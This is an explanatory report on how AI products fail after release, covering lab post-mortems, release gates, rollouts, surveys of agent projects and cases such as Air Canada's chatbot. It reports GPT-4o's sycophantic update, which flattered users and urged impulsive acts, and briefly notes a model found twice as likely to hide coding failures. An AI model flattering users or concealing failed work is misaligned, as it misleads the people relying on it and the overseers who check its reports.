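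Researchers can value an agent that often fails. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. In a survey of 101 people described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, so their work could continue when one failed. They still complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. Their enthusiasm doesn't prove that they were more productive, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

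According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would need to do them, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents. Anthropic's figure therefore doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds at the tasks people give it.

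Google does not appear to have published an equivalent figure for its own staff.

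## Release failures that the labs have explained

OpenAI and Anthropic have each released changes that made their products worse, reversed them, and published an account of how the changes got past their tests. OpenAI's best-known failure, in April 2025, came from the way it trained a model. Anthropic's failures in 2025 came from the servers that run its models, and those in 2026 came from the software around the models. Labs publish post-mortems only for failures they notice and choose to explain, so these cases show how releases go wrong but not how often.

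### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave no count of the people affected, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

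The technical cause was in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

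Adding user ratings as a second signal can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, showed no cause for alarm. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to get, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was giving better advice.

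Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

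OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were right in this case, but one case isn't enough to tell how often such doubts are right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, and testers may have had doubts about some that caused no trouble.

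### Anthropic's three serving faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Three separate faults had entered the system that runs the models, all within a month, but the models themselves had not changed. The system uses three kinds of hardware, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. The dates below come from InfoQ (2025), the software news site FAUN.dev and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

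| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips caused errors in generating tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler error | Software sometimes picked out the wrong tokens as the most likely | Haiku 3.5, 26 August to 5 September; Opus 3 until 12 September |

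The corrupted output was the easiest fault to see. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

The compiler error was harder to spot. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a particular chip. When Claude writes, the software finds the most likely next tokens, a step called top-k, then chooses among them. On Google's chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate version of top-k. A change to Anthropic's code exposed an old compiler error that made this version return wrong results under some conditions. Unlike ordinary rounding differences, this error could drop the most likely token entirely.

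The routing fault first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among its servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Routing was also "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service were affected much less, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's cloud the share stayed below 0.0004%. Two developers using the same model in the same week could therefore reach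 different conclusions about whether it had got worse.

The user reports were hard to interpret partly because each fault caused different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports did not point to one cause. Complaints that a model has got worse also often turn out to be unfounded, as Simon Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). He thought the Opus 4.1 case notable because Anthropic confirmed that an upgrade to its serving software had degraded the model for 56.5 hours.

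Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a bad token. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

This kind of fault is also hard to see in an average. If a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall success rate by only 0.08 points. Even in the worst hour, the drop is 1.6 points, about as much as scores typically varied between identical runs of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

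Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it isolate the faults. It published its full account on 17 September and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems itself. It promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the live service, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also denied ever lowering quality when demand is high. The technical explanation makes that denial plausible, but customers have no direct way to check it.

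### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, on 23 April, Anthropic published a second post-mortem about complaints of declining quality. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

The first change was a deliberate reduction in Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept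 the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

The second change, released on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made each edit. To reduce the cost of resuming a session, Anthropic's change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug caused the software to delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits early, because the service had to reprocess text that it would otherwise have stored.

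Human reviewers, automated code review and several layers of tests all missed the bug. So did Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code daily. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested versions built for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

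Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, along with the related code it needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was faulty, and a reviewer that also raises many false alarms would be much less useful on code with no known bugs.

The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added a short instruction limiting Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final replies. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

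Only the first two of the three changes were live at the same time, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the three as overlapping. Anthropic introduced the third six days after fixing the second. This would have looked like one long decline to a user who had complained in March and then saw a brief improvement.

Anthropic did not publish the number of users affected. InfoQ reports that some users criticised the account and thought it left out a further problem. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes, and acknowledged that computing power was scarce across the industry.

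### Complaints about OpenAI's Codex

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its coding agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, reports no single large problem that could explain a steady decline. It attributes the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and gradual changes in how people used the product. New features such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that work can continue, encouraged some of those changes.

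OpenAI found more definite faults in September 2026, after users complained about its new GPT-6 Astra model. The Chinese news site Sina (2026) reported on 12 September that Tibo, who leads the Codex product, had listed three main repairs:

- Some skills, which are saved instructions for particular kinds of work, came into use too often or kept the model from checking its own work. Their authors had written them for earlier models.
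- An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make the agent stop early or reply to an old message. OpenAI switched it off and estimated that it had affected 4,000 to 5,000 users.
- A few wrongly configured servers gave measurably worse results for the small share of requests that passed through them. OpenAI removed them.

This was a list of repairs rather than a full post-mortem, but the faults resemble Anthropic's. The server fault could badly affect a few customers while barely changing the average, as the routing fault did in 2025. The skills worked with one model and caused trouble with the next. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revise old instructions when moving to the new model. A company should therefore retest its carefully refined prompts before upgrading, even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark.

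### Tests that can block a launch

Companies often measure a behaviour without letting the result stop a release. Before April 2025, OpenAI could block a model based on certain safety tests, which mostly checked whether it would help malicious users do direct harm. It used tests of deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. After the GPT-4o failure, it promised to treat deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good.

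A release gate of this kind needs a test, a limit that the company sets before it sees the results, and someone with the authority to block the release. To test for sycophancy, for example, a developer can ask a model to assess the same business plans twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model praises the user's versions much more often, the company delays the release. Such a gate would probably have caught the GPT-4o update. Replaying old conversations with the new model, as OpenAI later did in Deployment Simulation, would provide more realistic prompts, but someone would still have to tell the grader to look for flattery.

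A broader set of release tests would also have caught the problem with Anthropic's length limit, since one of its evaluations detected the drop in scores once engineers ran it. If the drop was 3 percentage points and scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, just four runs of each version would usually have been enough to find it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

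Gates are much less effective against faults that arise after testing. No test of the model would have caught the 2025 routing fault, because the model itself was sound. Anthropic's staff had seen the small loss of quality from the lower effort setting and accepted it, so a gate would have stopped that change only if the company had set a stricter limit.

Two decisions from autumn 2026 show that release gates are now in use but don't guarantee a faultless product. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated digest of coverage by 15 outlets. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, although its own tests had found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures, according to Owen's *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures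 mean for you* (2026), which cites an article in The New Stack. Owen points out that the headline finding doesn't make clear which model OpenAI used for comparison. Whether the doubling is acceptable may depend on how often that model hid failures.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares their results with everyone else's. If nothing looks wrong after a set time, the company expands the release to 5%, then 25%, then everyone. Anthropic calls the waiting time a soak period and now plans to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent.

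The first group to receive an update has to be large enough to reveal a fault. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 normally leads to a complaint, and a bad update doubles that rate. In 10,000 conversations, the company would expect 20 complaints instead of 10, a difference that chance could produce. In 100,000, it would expect 200 instead of 100, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

One per cent of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was about five million people a week, so releasing the update to that share for a week would probably have produced the complaints that OpenAI saw over the weekend, without exposing the other 99%. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and drawn the wrong conclusion. A longer trial would have helped only if staff had read the complaints as well as counting the ratings.

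The wait also has to be long enough for the fault to appear. Anthropic's memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a ten-minute trial would have missed it, but one lasting a few days would have included many such sessions. The change to the effort setting might also have ended sooner, since users noticed it soon after release.

The routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for its first 24 days, then grew because of a second, unrelated change. Staging did not prevent this, because a company that stages each change separately can still miss a problem that arises when two changes interact.

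### Checks on the live service

Tests before release can't detect a server that someone misconfigures a month later. To detect such errors, a company can regularly send tasks with known answers to its live service, through the same route as customers' requests, and raise an alarm if the scores fall.

These checks work much better when the company records which server answered each request. In the earlier example, misrouted requests succeeded 10 points less often but lowered the overall average by at most 1.6 points. Detecting a 1.6-point fall would take about 14 benchmark runs before the change and 14 after, if scores vary as much as they did in the coding tests. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would show the full 10-point difference, usually with one run on each. The same comparison would probably have found the badly configured Codex servers.

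A program can detect some faults without a correct answer to compare against. One that counted Thai characters in replies to English questions, or checked whether code ran, would probably have caught the corrupted output within hours.

A live check must also resemble real use. Single questions would never have triggered the memory bug, which occurred only when a user came back after a break. A useful check would start a coding task, leave it for 61 minutes and then continue. It should run on the version that customers have. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code rather than a version for testing new features.

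### Rollback and reports from users

Companies make rollback possible by keeping the previous version ready to run, so they can move traffic back to it. Small changes are the quickest to reverse. OpenAI could edit GPT-4o's system prompt in one evening, while replacing the model took about a day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The delay before a rollback usually matters more than the rollback itself. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering model four days after it started the release. Anthropic took 34 days to restore its old effort setting. Changing a default is technically simple, but the company first tried to persuade users to adjust the setting themselves. Engineers also can't reverse a fault until they know which change caused it. When two or three faults overlap, users may still complain about one after another is fixed, so a correct repair can look like a failed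 one.

Rolling back a model doesn't undo the effects of answers it has already given. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice from the flattering version.

In every case that ended with a definite repair, user complaints helped the labs notice or find the fault. A useful report includes the conversation, the product version and the time, so that engineers can try to reproduce the problem. Claude Code has a /feedback command for sending such reports, and Anthropic credits the people who used it, or who posted specific examples online, with making the 2026 repairs possible. Anthropic's privacy rules also allow engineers to examine a conversation when a user sends it as feedback.

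Labs can tell customers about a problem before they understand it. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted a public notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), while it was still investigating. A business that sees such a notice can switch to another model or have staff check more of the work until the problem is over.

User reports are least useful when users enjoy a failure or don't notice it. The people in OpenAI's A/B test liked the model that flattered them. A shop's customers will quickly complain if its agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few will report a refund that was too large.

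## What surveys say about deployed systems and abandoned projects

Most companies never publish what happened when they deployed or abandoned a language model tool, so surveys are the main source of evidence. The most detailed survey of deployed agents, from 2025, found that most of the agents did short jobs under human supervision. There is much less survey evidence about failed projects. The widely repeated claim that 95% of AI pilots fail misdescribes a small study, and the research firm Gartner's figure of 40% for cancelled agent projects is a forecast.

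### Agents that reached their users

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked developers how they build and test agents for real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and 6 in the final stage of a pilot. They also collected 306 responses to an online survey and focused on the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 111 of the 306 respondents gave their system's stage. Many of the 86 also skipped later questions, so most results rest on far fewer answers.

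| Finding | Share | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| People check whether the agent's output is correct | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| Another language model judges the output | 52% | 31 survey respondents |
| Core technical performance is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 survey respondents |
| The team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
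| The agent follows a workflow that people set in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |

Even if the sample were random, 74% of 31 answers would be consistent with a true share of 57% to 86%. The finding that reliability is the main challenge comes from 11 of 29 people, who chose a category that also includes speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users.

The interviews give better evidence of what goes wrong. In seven case studies, the team's tests did not cover enough of the agent's work, so experts had to review its output while the team wrote more tests. In five, agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when they had to combine different kinds of data. In another group of five, which includes some of the same cases, the security and compliance rules of older company systems restricted what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

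Mistakes can also take a long time to discover. One team, whose agent handles insurance approvals, may learn of an error only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Programmers, by contrast, can run their tests within minutes. Of the five interviewed teams that had built a benchmark, one wrote it from scratch with experts and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

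Teams mostly coped by limiting what their agents could do. One agent that investigates faults in computer systems can read data and write a report, but an engineer has to make the repair. Another team keeps old models running beside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent adjusted to the previous model, as happened with OpenAI's Codex skills.

The sample has survivorship bias because it leaves out systems that teams abandoned before deployment. These results therefore don't show that short workflows make a project more likely to succeed. Suppose 100 projects limit their agents to ten steps, 50 allow more, and a fifth of each group reaches production. Short workflows would then make up 20 of the 30 deployed systems, or 67%, even though the limit made no difference.

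Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues give a partial comparison in an appendix, where agents tended to take more steps without human involvement when the data included prototypes, research projects and retired systems. They interpret this as teams reducing autonomy to make their agents dependable enough for production. That is plausible, but the prototypes are different systems from the deployed ones, and some were never meant for production. A proper test would follow a set of projects from the start and record which ones the teams abandoned.

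The study also doesn't measure how often the agents succeed. Reaching production shows that a company found an agent good enough to use under its own restrictions. The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and events about agents, and recommend treating the results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

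### Test results that do not lead to repairs

Even a team with good tests may not know what to do with the results. Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, at organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to large companies. Seventeen had trouble turning their results into improvements (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026).

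Some results were too vague to show what needed changing. One team tested a chatbot with a young woman who found it patronising, a problem the team had not noticed. Her complaint was useful, but the team could not tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, assigned personality, reply length or conversation structure.

Precise scores could be just as hard to use. Another participant's team measured "groundedness", or how well the customer's documents supported the answers. Nobody would say what the team should do if the score was 0.5, or whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score. The cause of a low score might be the model, the prompt, the software that finds documents, or a combination of these. With six components and two versions of each, there are 64 combinations to test.

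Anthropic traced one fault in Claude Code by removing lines from the prompt one at a time. By contrast, most of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed were still trying to turn informal checks into a repeatable process. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right.

One participant's account helps explain how a company can find that a tool is unreliable and still release it. The participant said that when an evaluation finds a fault late in development without offering a solution, colleagues tend to release the product anyway and promise to deal with the fault later. The study is too small to show how common this is, and evaluation software may have improved since early 2025.

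### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, Fortune, Forbes and other outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a spin-off from the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, its researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They gave these shares of organisations:

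| Stage reached | General-purpose models such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% includes every organisation outside the 5% that succeeded with a custom tool, even the 80% that never piloted one. As Rob Wiblin of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours points out in a 2026 video, about a quarter of the organisations that did pilot one succeeded. For general-purpose models, the same calculation gives a success rate of four in five.

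The standard for success was also high. Users or executives had to say that a custom tool had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that worked properly but only covered its costs could count as a failure. Challapally and colleagues write in their summary that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return", which does not follow from the table. They also describe the 5% sometimes as the share of organisations whose tools reached production and sometimes as the share of pilots "extracting millions in value".

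Critics noticed these problems within days. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor, who read the report several times and could not work out where the 95% came from. Werbach called on the project to release its full data or retract the report.

The sample is also small. Wiblin thinks the 5% probably comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organisations. Three successes in 52 would be compatible with a true rate from 2% to 16%. His corrected figure has the same weakness, since 20% of 52 is only about ten organisations, and three successes among ten would be compatible with a rate from 11% to 60%. Wiblin also goes too far when he concludes that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turn a profit. The table counts organisations rather than applications, and a productivity gain was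 enough to count as a success.

Wiblin also raises a conflict of interest. All four people named on the report work on AI agents, and the report recommends agents that remember and learn, naming NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. The report does not disclose this as a conflict. The researchers may sincerely believe in their recommendation, but the conflict is a reason for caution about their explanation of why pilots stall.

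Evidence of gains from AI is also biased. Raynovich cites a database of more than 130 companies that reported such gains, but acknowledges that it favours successes.

A Wharton report from October 2025 found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI, according to *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025). This figure and NANDA's could both be roughly right, because a company whose staff save time with ChatGPT can have a positive return even if it has no successful custom tools.

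### Gartner's forecasts and its later surveys

In June, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. This is a forecast that nobody can check until then, though people often quote it as a count of cancelled projects. In its announcement, Gartner also mentions a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about how much their organisations had invested in agents.

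Gartner blamed rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. One of its analysts, Anushree Verma, said the models available then could not pursue complex business goals on their own or follow detailed instructions over time. Her criticism concerned capability and reliability, and models have improved greatly since. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offered real ones, so some of the cancelled projects may never have involved a real agent.

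Gartner (2024) had made a similar forecast in July, predicting that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept by the end of 2025. A proof of concept is a small trial that tests whether an idea can work, so dropping some projects at that point is normal and may save money.

In November and December 2025, a later survey by Gartner (2026) asked 782 IT managers about the results of their companies' AI uses. They reported that 28% fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, 20% failed outright, and the remaining 52% fell somewhere in between. Someone could therefore accurately report either that 72% fell short of full success or that 80% avoided outright failure.

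Another survey, which Gartner published in September, shows how abandoning projects can improve a company's record. Between January and April, Gartner (2026) questioned 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. "High performers" reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Lower performers did not know the rate of return on 29% of theirs. But Gartner defined high performers partly by their habit of moving money away from weak projects or ending them. Suppose a company starts ten projects, four make money, and it ends five of the other six. If it counts only the projects still running, its success rate rises from 40% to 80% without any improvement in the tools.

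### Unreliability and the other reasons for stopping

A cancelled project is evidence of a reliability gap only if unreliability contributed to the decision. The shop with the refund agent could abandon it for several reasons, some unrelated to reliability.

| Reason | What happened at the shop | Would a more reliable agent have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | The agent paid refunds that it should have denied | Yes |
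| Cost | Its decisions were right, but it cost more to run than the clerks it replaced | No |
| Data | It correctly applied a returns policy that was out of date | Only if it could tell that the policy was old |
| Lack of demand | The clerks preferred to decide refunds themselves | Only if past mistakes had put them off |

These reasons are hard to separate in a survey because one can cause another. If the shop cancelled the agent because clerks had to check its drafts so carefully that it saved no time, the finance department would probably record the reason as cost or unclear business value. The underlying cause would still be unreliability, since a more reliable agent would have needed less checking.

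In *The GenAI Divide*, people rated how often different obstacles kept pilots from expanding. They rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common obstacle, followed by concern about the quality of the model's output. One chief information officer, who had seen dozens of demos that year, said, "Maybe one or two are genuinely useful."

Managers of computer systems gave a similar mix of reasons. Of those who had experienced setbacks, 38% said a skills shortage still held them back, and 38% of managers blamed a failure directly on poor or missing data. Many also said they had expected too much too soon. Failures were most common when companies wanted AI to repair systems automatically or manage whole workflows. Gartner considers this more than the tools could reliably do, so the problem it classes as excessive ambition is partly one of reliability.

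Lack of trust also overlaps with poor reliability. In September 2026, Semafor reported on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Respondents most often overrode an AI's decision because it had not been explained well enough, a reason they gave more than twice as often as the answer being wrong. But someone who can't see how an agent reached its answer can't easily tell whether it is wrong. None of these surveys can show what proportion of failed projects would have survived with a more reliable tool.

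### Evidence from 2026

Official statistics have a much better sample, but they cover adoption rather than failure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those the bureau asked. According to the abstract, about 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

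Two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones. This fits the finding that most deployed agents work under supervision, though the Census figures cover all kinds of AI. The Census Bureau contacts each business every 12 weeks for a year, so with added questions it could also find out how many firms stop using AI and why. No official survey from late 2026 appears to have measured this.

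The most recent figures on trust in agents come from *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), published by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they let agents change live software after automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure fell to 56%.

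The August survey had 140 respondents. About 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of the remaining 118, or roughly 66 people. Only 32% of the 118 already allowed such changes, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The 56% also includes the 24% who were still preparing to allow them.

If the July group was about the same size, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 19-point fall between two random samples. But the surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. People with final authority over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. That change probably doesn't explain the fall, because in July those people were more willing than average to allow unreviewed changes, and the share of them willing to do so dropped from 88% to 61%.

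The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt new software that fast, so at least part of the rise was probably due to different companies answering. The survey is therefore weak evidence that companies in general became more cautious in August.

In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI features before release also said that at least one feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that affected customers in the previous 12 months. The share of features that fail could be much lower than 61%. If each release had a 2% chance of causing such a failure, a company that made 47 releases in a year would have a 61% chance of at least one.

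## Where assistants failed inside organisations

Surveys count troubled projects but rarely explain how a particular tool went wrong. Tribunal rulings, audits, company statements and news reports give more detail on 13 cases between 2022 and late 2026. In ten of them, the tool gave wrong information or did something harmful. In all 13, people made a choice that caused the damage or failed to prevent it, such as publishing a report without checking its references or giving an agent too much access to a live system.

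### Wrong answers to the public

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the discount six days after the chat, and later learned from staff that the airline would not pay.

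British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in February 2024. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that an airline representative had admitted a year earlier that the chatbot used "misleading words". Air Canada still argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on a page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

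The ruling does not establish that a language model invented the policy, although people often cite the case as an example of this. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have scripted the wrong answer. Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and the tribunal had no evidence that the employee who quoted a fare mentioned the rule about claiming before travel. The ruling matters mainly for liability. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers now hold businesses responsible when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like policy.

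In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that used a language model to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and The City found that it was advising businesses to break the law. For example, it said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online.

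The chatbot was still unreliable in 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says that the chatbot told auditors it had no information about business rubbish disposal, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It could help with "any summer camp park program for 5 year old kid", but not when the auditors put the last words in a different order. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The technology office examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23, including one about who the mayor was.

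The office and the auditors drew different conclusions from the same user ratings. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative. The office divided the negative ratings by all the questions and got about 2%, which counts every unrated answer as satisfactory. People with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating, so 71% probably overstates dissatisfaction, but the ratings aren't enough to work out by how much.

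The office also claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate, but it had left some questions out of the calculation. When the auditors divided by every question asked, the weekly figures for August fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%, and those figures still did not count answers that the office had marked as having "room for improvement". At 90% accuracy, the chatbot would fail on about 220 of 2,200 questions. Officials, who had no plans to end the test, replied that generative AI may not always be consistent and pointed to a notice on the site warning that the chatbot was a test version.

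In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that the chatbot was costing around half a million dollars and that he would close it. The Markup (2026) reported that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000, but could not establish the maintenance cost. By then, the faults had been public for almost two years. The city could have limited the chatbot to finding official pages, or had staff answer legal questions, while it worked on the errors.

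### Too few people to answer the calls

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and said it resolved requests in under two minutes on average, down from 11.

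In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It did not publish a failure rate or the cost of the poorer service, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from wrong answers and how much from difficulty reaching staff.

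An average resolution time can hide this kind of problem, because if the assistant settles simple questions in seconds, the average falls even when people with complicated disputes wait longer than before. Klarna kept the assistant but changed how much human service it offered alongside it. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than at its launch.

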